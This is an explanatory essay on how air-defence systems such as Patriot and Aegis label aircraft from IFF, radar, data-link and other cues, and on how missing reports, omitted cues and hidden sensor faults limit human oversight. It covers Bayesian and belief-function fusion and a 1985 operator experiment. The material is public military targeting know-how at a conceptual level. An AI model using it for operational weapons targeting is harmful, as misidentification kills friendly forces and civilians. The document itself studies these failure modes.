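# Human oversight of automated identification systems that receive incomplete sensor data

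## How military systems identify a target and what they can leave out

Military target identification means deciding whether a detected aircraft, ship or vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral before anyone fires at it. In air defence, a computer does much of this work. It combines reports from radars, radio receivers and data links and labels each object, usually as friend, hostile or unknown. A human operator may be able to change the label or stop the shot. The label can be wrong for reasons the computer cannot detect. A report may not have arrived, the designers may have left a relevant fact out of the program, or a sensor may have failed without anyone telling the operator. Human oversight helps to the extent that the operator can notice and correct such errors.

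Friendly fire, or fratricide, is a mistaken attack by a force on its own side or an ally. American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress. Misidentification is seldom the only cause. The study found that failures of command, communication and coordination contribute at least as much.

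Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters in March 2026, during an Iranian attack, according to a US Central Command statement reported in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members ejected safely. The shooter was apparently a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18, not a ground battery, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). If so, the incident shows that people misidentify aircraft too.

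### From radar echo to the decision to fire

When a fighter returning from a strike flies towards a missile battery on its own side, the battery's radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes from the airframe. One echo gives a position, and a series of them lets the computer open a track, its running record of the object's position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. The echo alone gives little information about identity. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains that in civilian air traffic control, the main radar alone would show the controller only lines moving across a screen. A secondary radar adds the aircraft's identity and altitude by querying its transponder, an automatic radio responder.

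The next step is to label the track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a US doctrine reissued in 2023, describes an "ID matrix", a logic tree that sorts a track into a class such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown and follows it for as long as it stays in the area. Some systems use finer grades. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, took five labels from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system: "friend", "unknown-assume friend", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume enemy" and "hostile". In general, only "hostile" would lead directly to an attack.

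Identifying a target is a separate step from deciding to fire on it. US doctrine distinguishes between the authority to assign an identity, the authority to commit (which allows a unit to send a fighter towards the target or point a radar at it), and the authority to engage. Rules of engagement determine how to handle doubtful cases. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that these rules contain an assumption about ambiguous targets, either that they are friendly until proven hostile or that they are hostile until proven friendly. A target labelled "unknown" can therefore be fired on under one set of rules but not under another.

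Holding fire whenever there is doubt would not solve the problem. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that a force that never fires will avoid friendly-fire losses but suffer heavy losses to the enemy, while one that fires at everything will kill many of its own. Total casualties are lowest at a point between these extremes. Better identification shifts that point because a commander can fire more freely at the same risk to friendly forces.

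### Where evidence of identity comes from

A cue is one piece of evidence about identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish between positive and procedural identification. Positive identification uses evidence such as a coded reply, a sighting or a physical measurement, while procedural identification is based on whether the aircraft follows airspace rules.

The most familiar cue is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly transponder answers with a valid code. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the 1993 study, describes the Mark XII system of that time. An antenna mounted with the radar antenna sends a query towards the target at 1.03 gigahertz. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz in all directions, and the battery uses the direction of its own beam to work out which aircraft answered. In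 the unencrypted modes, the spacing between two pulses in the query indicates the type of question. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, so it can carry 2¹² = 4,096 different numbers.

An enemy could trigger or imitate such a simple exchange, so Mode 4 added encryption. Each query has four timing pulses followed by up to 32 coded pulses that prove it is valid. The transponder ignores an invalid query and answers a valid one with three pulses after one of sixteen possible delays. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the successor, Mode 5, which has newer encryption for both query and reply.

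A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The Defense Science Board describes an aircraft that does not reply as "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile". A friendly fighter may have a broken transponder or the wrong code, a jammer may block the exchange, and a neutral aircraft has no military code to send.

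Link 16 is the data link over which US and allied units share tracks and report their own position and identity. A fighter sends out its location without being asked, and a ship or battery on the network can match that report to a radar track. The network also carries other units' judgements, which are useful, but Ralston observes that an identity on such a network may derive from an earlier IFF attempt or a sighting elsewhere. When the network and the local sensor agree, a system may therefore be counting one observation twice.

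IFF and self-reports depend on the target's cooperation, so they can confirm friends but can do little to identify enemies. Other cues, such as the radar signature, need no cooperation. The spinning blades inside a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the radar echo, in a pattern characteristic of the engine. The pattern can't distinguish between aircraft that use the same engine, such as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport, an example given by the Office of Technology Assessment. The method also needs a suitable angle between radar and target. A high-resolution radar, still in development when the study appeared, would use pulses a few billionths of a second long to pick out the separate reflecting surfaces of an airframe. It would also need a catalogue of how every potentially hostile aircraft type appears on radar from every angle.

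Intercepted emissions are another cue. Each type of radar and radio transmits at characteristic frequencies, and radars also have characteristic pulse shapes and repetition rates, so a passive receiver can often identify the equipment aboard an aircraft. The receiver gets no information from an aircraft that isn't transmitting. Equipment also doesn't reliably show which side an aircraft is on when both sides have bought the same type, as in the Gulf War.

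Flight profile covers speed, altitude, heading and point of origin. When a surveillance aircraft tracks a plane from the moment it leaves an enemy runway, the plane's origin is very good evidence of its identity, but only while the track lasts. If the plane passes behind a mountain, or flies so close to a friendly aircraft that the radar can no longer separate the two, the echo that appears afterwards has no known origin. Doctrine also allows operators to extend the identity of one aircraft to others flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and accept that it can endanger friendly aircraft as well as protect enemy ones.

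Air defences can use an aircraft's location as a cue to whether it is friendly. Missile batteries defend a strip of airspace that friendly aircraft may cross only through undefended lanes, called safe-passage corridors. Commanders move these lanes often because the enemy can watch where friendly aircraft cross. An aircraft in the strip but outside the lanes is treated as suspect, though it is doubtful how far this cue can be trusted. In 1991 friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air-defence areas many times, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and no ground battery shot one down, because Patriot missile units were under standing orders not to fire at aircraft at all.

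People still trust visual sighting more readily than any other cue, though a Soviet-built Su-27 seen head-on looks much like an American F-14. The main limitation of visual sighting is range. Many modern missiles can reach targets far beyond visual range, so a returning fighter will probably be a symbol on a screen when someone decides whether to fire on it.

### Hawk and Patriot in the 1980s

A person or a computer has to combine these cues, which often conflict. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) compared how two US Army missile systems did this. It describes equipment from the early 1980s and is no guide to the software in a present-day battery, but it clearly shows the two ends of the range.

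In the improved Hawk system, a tactical control officer and an assistant identified aircraft, particularly when the battery had lost contact with headquarters. They manually sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, compared the track with flight plans and corridors, and checked speed, altitude and bearing against limits for friendly aircraft. They also considered information from other units and watched for hostile acts, such as attacking friendly troops or dropping chaff (material that confuses radar). If an aircraft did not reply, flew outside the corridor and approached too fast, they might declare it hostile. If it did not reply and flew too fast but stayed inside the corridor, the rules did not determine how to classify it, and the crew relied on experience.

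Patriot took in much the same information, but at its highest level of automation the computer identified aircraft by calculation instead of leaving this to the crew's judgement. It scored each aircraft on factors such as IFF response, speed, altitude and passage over restricted areas, weighted and combined the scores, and labelled the aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown. The simplest rule of this kind is a weighted sum, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where x is the score on a factor and w its weight, with one cut-off for "hostile" and another for "friendly". Ralston's paper develops a probabilistic (Bayesian) method of combining cues. The computer also sent the IFF challenges automatically. The officer could change the weights or reverse a label, but Chinnis and colleagues thought this unlikely in most cases. Personnel who had worked with Patriot told them of boredom, lack of confidence in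 the automatic mode, and so many automatic challenges that they damaged the transponders of the challenged aircraft.

The Patriot missile system had separate settings for identifying targets and for engaging them. According to a 1987 U.S. Army field manual, identification could be automatic or manual, and engagement could be automatic or semiautomatic. In semiautomatic mode, the computer recommended targets and waited for the operator's command. A crew could therefore let the computer decide what was hostile and still control whether to fire. This is weaker control than it sounds, because an operator who accepts the computer's identification has little reason to withhold the command.

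Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, but the 2017 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still lists Patriot and Aegis among the systems that can identify targets automatically. According to the doctrine, automatic identification can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification when the sky is crowded, but it can also misidentify targets, which can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or unintended protection for the enemy.

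### Three gaps in the evidence

An automatic label can rest on incomplete evidence in three ways, and it matters a great deal which one has occurred.

A missing report is a cue that the algorithm has a field for but did not receive. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they switched off their IFF transponders as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query would make the transponder transmit and reveal their position. If such a pilot returns with the transponder still off, the battery's challenge gets no reply. The designers could foresee this and decide in advance what the algorithm should do with an empty field.

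An omitted cue is one that the algorithm was never built to use. Chinnis and colleagues created this situation in a laboratory simulation of air defence, where a computer labelled aircraft from four cues. A fifth cue was visible on the radar display, and the instructions to participants hinted at its meaning by mentioning where the friendly and hostile air bases lay, but the computer did not use it. They called it the "extra cue", meaning a cue that the operator can use and the algorithm does not. Outside the laboratory, such omissions are unintentional. A program contains the factors and ways of reasoning that its designers took from specialists, and Chinnis and colleagues argued that in a complicated field these are never guaranteed to cover everything relevant. Because the algorithm has no field for an omitted cue, it cannot flag the cue as missing, and its evidence is complete by its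 own standards.

A hidden fault is a failure in a sensor or data link that the operator's display does not show. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The Washington Times (2025), reporting on the Navy's investigation, wrote that operators who had just come on shift did not know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and that the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The operators lacked sensor status, which is information about whether a sensor or link is working, as distinct from what it reports about targets.

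On the screen, a hidden fault can look exactly like a missing report, since in both cases there is no IFF reply. A missing reply is at least weak evidence that the aircraft is not a friend if the interrogator works, but it is no evidence if the interrogator is broken, because then no aircraft's reply would appear. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a later manual, describes programs that detect failures within the firing unit, but such checks would not reveal a failed transponder in another unit's aircraft.

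### What the operator may do

An operator can have one of four roles. In the first, which Chinnis and colleagues call manual, the machine displays the cues and the operator labels every target, roughly as the Hawk crew did. In the second, override, the machine labels every target and the operator may reverse a label. In the third, referral, which they call screening, the machine labels the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the operator. In their simulation, the machine marked an aircraft "unknown" and referred it to the operator when fewer than three of its four cues agreed. In the fourth, the operator has no part in identification, and the algorithm's label stands.

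Having a person label every aircraft gives that person the most control but also the most work, and by 1996 the Defense Science Board considered the burden of merging so many sources by hand excessive. Letting the machine label aircraft and the operator override it reduces the work, but the operator has to find the wrong labels among many right ones. Referral directs the operator to particular aircraft, but its weakness is how the machine picks them. A computer can measure conflict among the cues it has, but an omitted cue or a hidden fault may not produce any conflict. The machine may then label the aircraft with full confidence and never refer it to the operator.

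An operator does not automatically know more than the machine. If the operator has only the same missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply to go on, and does not know that a fault caused it, they may only confirm the computer's error. Whether an operator can supply what the machine lacks depends on what other information reaches them, whether they have time to use it, and whether anything prompts them to look.

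## How identification algorithms handle missing evidence

An air-defence computer often has to label an aircraft when some sensors have reported nothing. Designers can program it to ignore the missing data, treat the lack of data as evidence, or calculate the remaining uncertainty separately. The same aircraft can get a different label under each method.

### How cues combine

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, the odds of hostility are 1 to 9 before any sensor reports. The rule multiplies these odds by the cue's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the cue is if the target is hostile than if it is friendly:

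odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | hostile) / P(cue | friendly)

Here P(cue | hostile) means the probability of the cue if the aircraft is hostile. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Dividing the final odds by one plus those odds converts them to a probability.

With several cues, the rule multiplies the odds by each cue's ratio, provided the cues are independent. Two cues are independent here if, among aircraft on the same side, one gives no information about the other. Ralston gives the example of a ground observer, whose ability to recognise an aircraft does not depend on whether its transponder works. If two cues come from the same source, multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence twice.

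Ralston worked through an example of a system with four sources, using invented figures. A hostile aircraft fails to answer an IFF challenge with probability 0.9 and a friendly one with probability 0.4, so a missing reply multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 2.25. An indication of "hostile" multiplies the odds by 5 if it comes from a visual sighting, by 6 if it comes from the radar signature and by 4 if it comes from the data network. If all four sources point to an enemy, the odds are multiplied by 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270. Starting odds of 1 to 9 then become 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

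The label also depends on the penalty for a mistake. Ralston assigned a penalty to each wrong label and calculated the likelihood ratio above which "hostile" has a lower average penalty than the next label down, "unknown-assume enemy". This threshold rises in proportion to the number of friendly aircraft per hostile one. With his penalties, the threshold is 81 when nine aircraft in ten are friendly, and the system labels only 13% of hostile aircraft and 0.06% of friendly ones "hostile". When 99 in 100 are friendly, which he thought possible after several days of a successful air campaign, the threshold is about 890. The strongest combination of cues gives a ratio of only 270, so the system never labels anything "hostile".

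### When silence counts as evidence

Skipping a missing cue amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. An algorithm can instead treat "no reply" as an observation with its own likelihood ratio. Ralston does this for all his sources, each of which always produces some output, even if that output is "cannot identify".

The two methods agree when a sensor is equally likely to fail to identify friendly and hostile aircraft. In Ralston's example, an observer fails to identify 40% of both hostile and friendly aircraft, so the ratio of the hostile failure rate to the friendly one is 1. The data network, however, has no identity for 75% of hostile aircraft and 25% of friendly ones, so its ratio is 3.

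Small likelihood ratios can combine to change the probability of hostility substantially. Suppose all four of Ralston's sources return no result. The ratios are 2.25 for IFF, 1 for the sighting, 1.09 for the radar signature and 3 for the network, and their product is about 7.4. The probability of hostility rises from 10% to 45%, and under his thresholds the system labels the aircraft "unknown-assume enemy", although no source has identified it. If the program had skipped the four missing results, the probability would have stayed at 10% and the label would have been "unknown-assume friend".

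Counting silence as evidence is reasonable if the sensor works. With a more reliable IFF system, again using illustrative figures, a friendly aircraft might fail to reply 5% of the time and a hostile one 99% of the time. If 900 of 1,000 aircraft are friendly and 100 are hostile, the battery gets no reply from 45 friendly aircraft and 99 hostile ones, so 69% of the 144 silent aircraft are hostile. The likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8 gives the same result, raising the odds that an aircraft is hostile from 1 to 9 to 2.2 to 1.

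This calculation assumes that the interrogator, the unit that sends the challenge, is working. Let f be the probability that it has failed, so that every aircraft seems silent. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

[f + (1 − f) × 0.99] / [f + (1 − f) × 0.05]

A small chance of failure makes a large difference because it adds far more silent friends than silent hostiles.

| Chance that the interrogator has failed | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
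|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.8 | 69% |
| 5% | 10.2 | 53% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

A program that leaves f out of the formula effectively sets it to zero. When the interrogator is broken, the program will report 69% instead of the correct 10%, and nothing in its output will look unusual.

Missing replies from several aircraft can reveal a fault in the interrogator. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the interrogator has failed, and then three aircraft in a row do not reply. If the interrogator is working, the chance that any one aircraft is silent is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 14.4%, and the chance that all three are silent is about 0.3%. If it has failed, the chance that all three are silent is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault rises from 1% to 77%. A program that scores each track separately misses this because it treats each silence as evidence only about that aircraft.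 However, the calculation assumes that the three aircraft arrived independently, and three enemy aircraft attacking together would also be silent.

All these results depend on the figures the designers put in. Ralston considered accurate sensor figures the most critical part of his method and probably the most difficult to obtain. Sensor performance varies with range, altitude and the angle of the aircraft, and he doubted anyone could measure it under every condition. As a stopgap, he suggested asking a panel of experts. A failure rate of 5% measured in exercises would be far too low on a day when half the returning aircraft had the wrong codes.

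### NATO's procedure

NATO has a standard for this kind of calculation, called the Identification Data Combining Process. The 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, since replaced by a later edition, includes a section on combining sources that depend on one another. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes the process and how Airbus Defence and Space extended it to new sensors.

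The program first matches a sensor report to a track. It then uses a table to look up the probability of that report given each property the sensor can detect. For IFF, the property would be whether the aircraft has a working transponder with the right code. A second table gives the probability that aircraft of each force have that property. Suppose that 96% of friendly aircraft have such a transponder and that a challenge to one of them fails 1% of the time. The chance that a friend does not reply is then 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1, or about 5%, the figure used above.

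The second table puts very different sources into a common form. Civilian ships, for example, broadcast a number that contains the country of registration. The number does not directly indicate military allegiance, but a table can relate countries to own, enemy and non-aligned forces. (Bodenmüller warns that anyone can easily fake these broadcasts.) The program multiplies the results from all sources and applies Bayes' rule, starting from the expected mix of forces in the area. It then recommends the label with the lowest expected loss, using a table that rates how harmful each wrong label would be. Commanders can prepare several such loss tables, such as one for peace and one for a period of tension.

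The standard handles a known sensor problem by swapping tables. Bodenmüller explains that if a radar is being jammed, the program can use a different second table for it. This corresponds to the last row of the table above, where silence from a broken interrogator has a ratio of 1. But a person or monitoring program has to detect the problem first, and until then the calculation continues with the table for a working sensor.

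A separate check compares the sources in pairs and flags conflicts, where one source makes an identity very likely and the other makes it very unlikely. The program also compares the combined result with the expected mix of forces and can alert the operator to either kind of mismatch. This would catch some hidden faults. For example, if a friendly fighter reports its position over Link 16 but does not answer the IFF challenge, the two sources disagree. If the link has also failed, neither source provides data, so there is no disagreement to flag.

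Bodenmüller also recommends that units exchange the probabilities from each source instead of only their final labels. Link 16 passes on the final label, so a ship that receives "hostile" from another unit can't tell whether the label came from a clear radar signature or largely from missing replies. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, by Stroscher and Schneider, describes a German prototype, built on a draft of the standard, that gave the operator a recommended identity and an explanation.

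### Assigning belief to sets of identities

Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possible identity before any evidence arrives. A designer with no information might assign one third each to friendly, hostile and neutral. These probabilities depend on how the designer defines the categories. If the designer splits "neutral" into airliners and private aircraft, an even division lowers the probability of "hostile" from a third to a quarter, although nobody has learned anything about the aircraft.

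The transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets published in 1990, avoids this by letting belief rest on a set of identities. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) applies it to military targets. Let Ω be the full list of identities. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among subsets of Ω. Belief in the set {friendly, neutral} is belief that the aircraft is one or the other, without favoring either. Total ignorance is a belief of 1 in Ω. Splitting "neutral" into two identities leaves that belief at 1, because it still rests on the whole list.

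To combine two reliable sources, the model multiplies each belief from one source by each belief from the other and assigns the product to the identities that the two sets have in common. Suppose a radar signature shows an engine found in friendly transports and neutral airliners but in no enemy aircraft. The designers assign 0.7 of the belief to {friendly, neutral} and leave 0.3 on "any identity", because the reading may be wrong. The aircraft also does not answer IFF, so they assign 0.6 to {hostile, neutral} and leave 0.4 on "any identity", because the interrogator may have failed.

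| | No IFF reply: hostile or neutral (0.6) | No IFF reply: any identity (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature: friendly or neutral (0.7)** | neutral: 0.42 | friendly or neutral: 0.28 |
| **Signature: any identity (0.3)** | hostile or neutral: 0.18 | any identity: 0.12 |

The model assigns no belief to "hostile" alone. The sets that include "hostile" hold 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, which is the most belief that further evidence from reliable sources could move to "hostile" alone. The model therefore gives a range for hostility, from 0 to 0.30, where Bayes' rule would give one number. It also shows that 0.12 of the belief still represents complete ignorance.

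When the system has to decide, Farrell's method replaces the range with ordinary probabilities by dividing the belief in each set evenly among its members. In this example the result is 69% neutral, 18% friendly and 13% hostile. With no evidence, the conversion gives one third each, the same even split that the model was supposed to avoid. An operator can use the separate share for ignorance only if the display shows it.

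The designers must also decide how much a missing reply should count. If they treat silence as no information, they put all of that source's belief on "any identity", and combining it with the signature leaves the signature's beliefs unchanged. The probability of "neutral" is then 45%, down from 69%. Choosing 0.6 or 0 for the silence is like choosing the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, and requires the same knowledge of the interrogator.

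Farrell's version is more helpful when it is unclear which aircraft a report belongs to. He then uses a second rule, which assumes only that at least one source is right and assigns each product to all the identities in either set. For the two reports above, this rule assigns all the belief to "any identity". This result is cautious, but it is fair if the signature and the silence may have come from different aircraft.

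The same problem arises when two tracks cross. Suppose the system has identified one aircraft as an enemy and the other as civilian, and the radar briefly can't separate them. Farrell's method gives both tracks the combined, ambiguous identity when they part. If later evidence shows that one of them is civilian, the program can deduce that the other is the enemy. If the system didn't record the ambiguity, an operator might see old evidence of hostility attached to the civilian aircraft, an error that Farrell warns could be catastrophic.

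### What conflict between sources means

Beliefs can also contradict each other, when two sets have no identity in common. The older Dempster–Shafer theory, from which the transferable belief model developed, discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest. Farrell illustrates the danger with Lotfi Zadeh's well-known example. One doctor thinks a patient's headaches are 99% likely to be migraine and 1% likely to be a stroke. Another thinks they are 99% likely to be allergies and 1% likely to be a stroke. Stroke is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so scaling up makes it 100% certain. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from these figures.

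The transferable belief model does not rescale the remaining belief to total 100%. It assigns 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% to stroke and the other 99.99% to the empty set, which represents the possibility that none of the listed diagnoses is correct. Farrell calls this an open-world assumption. In an identification system, it allows for an aircraft type that the designers did not list.

The example is weaker evidence against the older methods than it looks, because the absurd result depends on each doctor completely ruling out the other's diagnosis. If each had given the other's diagnosis a 1% chance and lowered their own to 98%, Bayes' rule would have put the probability of a stroke at about 0.5%. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes a similar remedy in Horizon, a 1990s prototype for submarine sonar crews. Before combining sources, Horizon moves part of each source's belief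 to "any identity". It moves nothing for a source rated "certain", 20% for "probable" and 40% for "possible". With a 20% reduction for both doctors, even the Dempster–Shafer rule gives stroke a probability below 1%. Weakening every source can leave the result inconclusive, however, and Mansell suggested that operators could then repeat the calculation without the reductions.

Belief in the empty set is also a doubtful sign of an unlisted target. Mansell lists three possible explanations for a high value: strong conflict in the evidence, a target whose signature is missing from the database, or a target that is disguising itself. A faulty sensor or a report attached to the wrong track could also cause the conflict. The value never falls as the first combination rule adds sources, because the intersection of the empty set with any other set is empty. An operator can infer from a high value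 that something is wrong, but can infer little about the cause.

Researchers disagree about whether the choice of theory matters much in practice. Jeun and Younker (2015) applied Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer methods to an example of identifying several targets and to a medical diagnosis, and argued that both methods lead to the same decision from the same data. Two examples aren't enough to establish that in general. But the choice of theory probably matters less than how designers treat missing sensor reports and sensor faults, which they must decide whichever theory they use.

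### A 2026 test and the problem of missing inputs

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) tested a method of this kind on simulated aircraft. The simulation included eight target types, among them fighters, bombers, airliners, helicopters and missiles, with 500 20-second flight paths for each type. Three machine-learning programs classified each second of flight from speed, acceleration, altitude, turn rate and radar echo strength. The method then combined the outputs across the three programs and over time.

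One identification method names a group when the evidence can't separate its members. It uses two groups, one of bombers and airliners and the other of military and civilian helicopters. When the classifiers disagree within a group, the method assigns the disputed belief to the group. It reached 88% accuracy, compared with 85% for standard Dempster–Shafer combination and 81% for the best single classifier. The number of misclassified one-second samples from bomber flights fell from 475 to 251.

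The scoring partly explains the improvement. An answer could name a group of types and counted as correct if the group included the true one, so "bomber or airliner" was correct for a bomber. As the researchers argue, admitting doubt is better than calling a bomber an airliner, but an air-defence crew still has to find out which it is. The simulation also gave bombers and airliners the same range of speeds, so its design was part of the reason they were hard to tell apart.

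Bhutia and colleagues also predicted whether each target was hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. Their method scored 93%, the same as a simple decision tree that did not combine evidence over time. The standard Dempster–Shafer rule scored 85% because it still counted early evidence after the target's behaviour had changed. Their method instead discards the accumulated belief and starts again when new evidence differs too much from it.

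Each classifier's average error rate determined the share of belief assigned to "any type", which represents ignorance. For a classifier that was right 81% of the time, that share was 19%. The share accurately summarizes past performance, but it is the same on every flight, so it would stay at 19% even if a sensor failed.

The researchers tested the method with random noise added to the inputs. Accuracy in recognising the target type fell from 87% to 82% at a moderate noise level (0.5 on their scale), and to 73% at the highest level. They did not test the method with a sensor removed, and it assumes synchronised measurements from all sensors at every step. Adding noise is a poor test of how the method would handle a missing sensor, because a noisy speed reading still carries some information about speed.

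A missing input is harder to handle with a trained classifier than with Bayes' rule and independent cues. Under Bayes' rule, the program can drop one ratio and multiply the rest, but a classifier that has learned from all its inputs together has no separate ratio to drop. Designers can fill the gap with a typical value, which can make the target look more ordinary than it is, or they can train the classifier on examples with whole sensors deleted. If they delete sensors at random, the classifier learns to ignore the gap. If the gaps follow the pattern of real operations, where hostile aircraft seldom answer IFF, it learns to treat the gap as evidence of a hostile aircraft, so a failed interrogator can make a friendly one look hostile. In both cases the program must be able to tell a missing value from a real one, and it may mistake the constant zeros from a faulty sensor for real readings.

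### Automating the plausibility check

An operator may reject a label because it makes no sense in the situation. George, Banerjee and Moore (2018), in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, tried to automate this judgement in work funded by the US Missile Defense Agency. They asked what an operator should do if a sensor reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, first over Kiev and then over New York. Accepting both reports ignores common sense, but automatically rejecting any surprising report makes the sensor useless. The operator might raise the confidence to 90% for Kiev and cut it to 0.01% for New York, but George and colleagues wanted a consistent method for such corrections.

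The method defines context as knowledge of which objects tend to appear together. For each context, it uses past images or expert estimates to establish how often each type of object occurs and how strongly the types are correlated. The program uses these figures to predict the mix of objects in a scene, then looks for identities that fit both this prediction and the sensor readings, giving less weight to readings with higher reported uncertainty. The model is called "hierarchical" because the context shapes the expected mix, which in turn influences the identity assigned to each object.

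One identification algorithm was tested on an invented missile attack. A sensor identifies one warhead as an "Acme" with 99% confidence. Its reading of a second warhead is blurred, and that warhead could equally well be an Acme, a "Triozap" or a third type. Based on the sensor alone, the probability that it is a Triozap is 33%. This rises to 67% if the attacker is a country that often launches Acmes and Triozaps together, and falls to 16% if it is a country that rarely uses Triozaps and rarely launches them with Acmes. The precise values are uncertain, since four sampling methods gave results between 11% and 19% for one country.

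A test with everyday photographs showed how much an identification can depend on choosing the right context. One object was clearly a dog, and the researchers assumed that a second, blurred object was equally likely to be another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. With the same sensor evidence, statistics from animal pictures lowered the probability of skis from 33% to 0.65%, while statistics from sports pictures raised it to 64%.

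When the context is unknown, the program can average over the contexts on its list, weighted by how well each fits the scene. This average leaves out any country not on the list. A country's first attack with a particular weapon would also look implausible, because the statistics come from the past. Similarly, the correction for New York would remove many false alarms, but it would also hide a real attack if the sensor reading was uncertain.

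The method corrects only readings that the sensor reports as uncertain. When the sensor reports high confidence, the program leaves the reading almost unchanged. George and colleagues compare this case to a person who is sure of having seen a tiger. This makes sense for a working sensor, but a faulty one may report a wrong identity with high confidence, and the program then accepts the kind of reading that most needs a plausibility check.

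Designers can keep giving an identification program more context. For example, a map of the air bases would let it use the extra cue in Chinnis and colleagues' simulation like any other cue. But the program would still lack information its designers had not thought to include, such as a radio message that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning outside its corridor.

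## What an operator can add, and which targets to refer to one

In a 1985 air-defence simulation, Chinnis and colleagues measured how well operators used evidence that the computer lacked. They published every probability in the simulation, so readers can compare the operators' performance with the best possible performance.

### The 1985 experiment

Chinnis and colleagues recruited 24 novices from schools and universities in northern Virginia for the US Army Research Institute. Each participant had to protect a town by shooting down hostile aircraft and letting friendly ones through. A radar picture showed the aircraft and the safe-passage corridors. Aircraft took about a minute to come within missile range. A second screen listed each aircraft's altitude, IFF result and radio frequency. The computer labeled each aircraft using those three cues and whether it was in a corridor.

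Only the participant could use the extra cue, which was the side of the radar picture where the aircraft appeared. The hostile air base lay beyond the top left corner and the friendly one beyond the top right. Half the aircraft were hostile. Each of the computer's four cues was right for 60% of aircraft, independently of the others, and the extra cue was right for 76%. Every cue was present for every aircraft, so the experiment tested a cue omitted from the computer, and its results don't apply to missing reports or faulty sensors.

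Participants did not know these percentages. They had to work out the value of each cue from a practice block of 250 aircraft and from constant feedback. An aircraft they had handled wrongly began to flash, and the screen showed a running score. They earned six cents for each aircraft they identified correctly, or about $9 an hour.

Each participant completed a two-hour session under each of three arrangements. In the manual session, the computer marked every aircraft "unknown". In the override session, it labelled every aircraft by the majority of its four cues and picked a label at random when the cues split two against two. In the referral session, it marked aircraft with evenly split cues "unknown" and labelled the rest. Each session included a low load, with six aircraft on the screen and a new one every 11 seconds, and a high load, with 15 aircraft and a new one every 4 seconds.

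The published results cover only the ties, where two of the computer's cues pointed to "hostile" and two to "friendly". The best response to a tie is to follow the extra cue, so Chinnis and colleagues counted any response that did so as optimal, even when the cue turned out to be wrong. A computer that guesses gives the optimal response half the time.

| Optimal responses to ties | Manual | Referral | Override | Computer alone |
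|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load (6 aircraft) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 50% |
| High load (15 aircraft) | 61.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 50% |

All six results with a human operator were better than 50%, by margins that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. Participants had learned to use a cue whose value nobody had explained to them, though some learned it much better than others. Across all sessions, the best participant gave the optimal response to 372 of 408 ties and the weakest to 227. Guessing would give about 204.

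At low load, the choice of arrangement made no detectable difference. At high load, the manual score fell by 13 points and the override score by 7, while the referral score fell by only about 1. (The researchers printed a test statistic of exactly zero for that last change, which can't be right because the two averages differ. Recalculating it from the individual scores gives 0.46, which is still far from significant.)

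The pace of decisions probably explains much of this. Ties make up 34.6% of aircraft, so at high load the referral arrangement produced an "unknown" about every 11.6 seconds. Aircraft arrived at almost the same rate in the manual session at low load, so a participant who had 15 aircraft with referral made about as many decisions as one who had six and labelled them all. Their scores were similar.

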